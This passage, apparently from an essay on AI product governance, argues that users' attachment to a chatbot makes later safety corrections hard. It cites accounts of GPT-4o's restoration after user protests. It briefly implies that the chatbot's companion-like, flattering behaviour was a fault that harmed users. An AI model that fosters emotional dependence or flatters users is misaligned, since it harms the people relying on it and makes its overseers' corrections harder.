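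The pressure also increases once people grow fond of a product. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that users' attachment makes later safety updates politically or commercially difficult, so the best time to control a chatbot's behaviour is before many people become attached. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that the users whose protests led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o described it as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. A company that discovers the fault in next-day return after a year may face opposition to any change from the users it has harmed.
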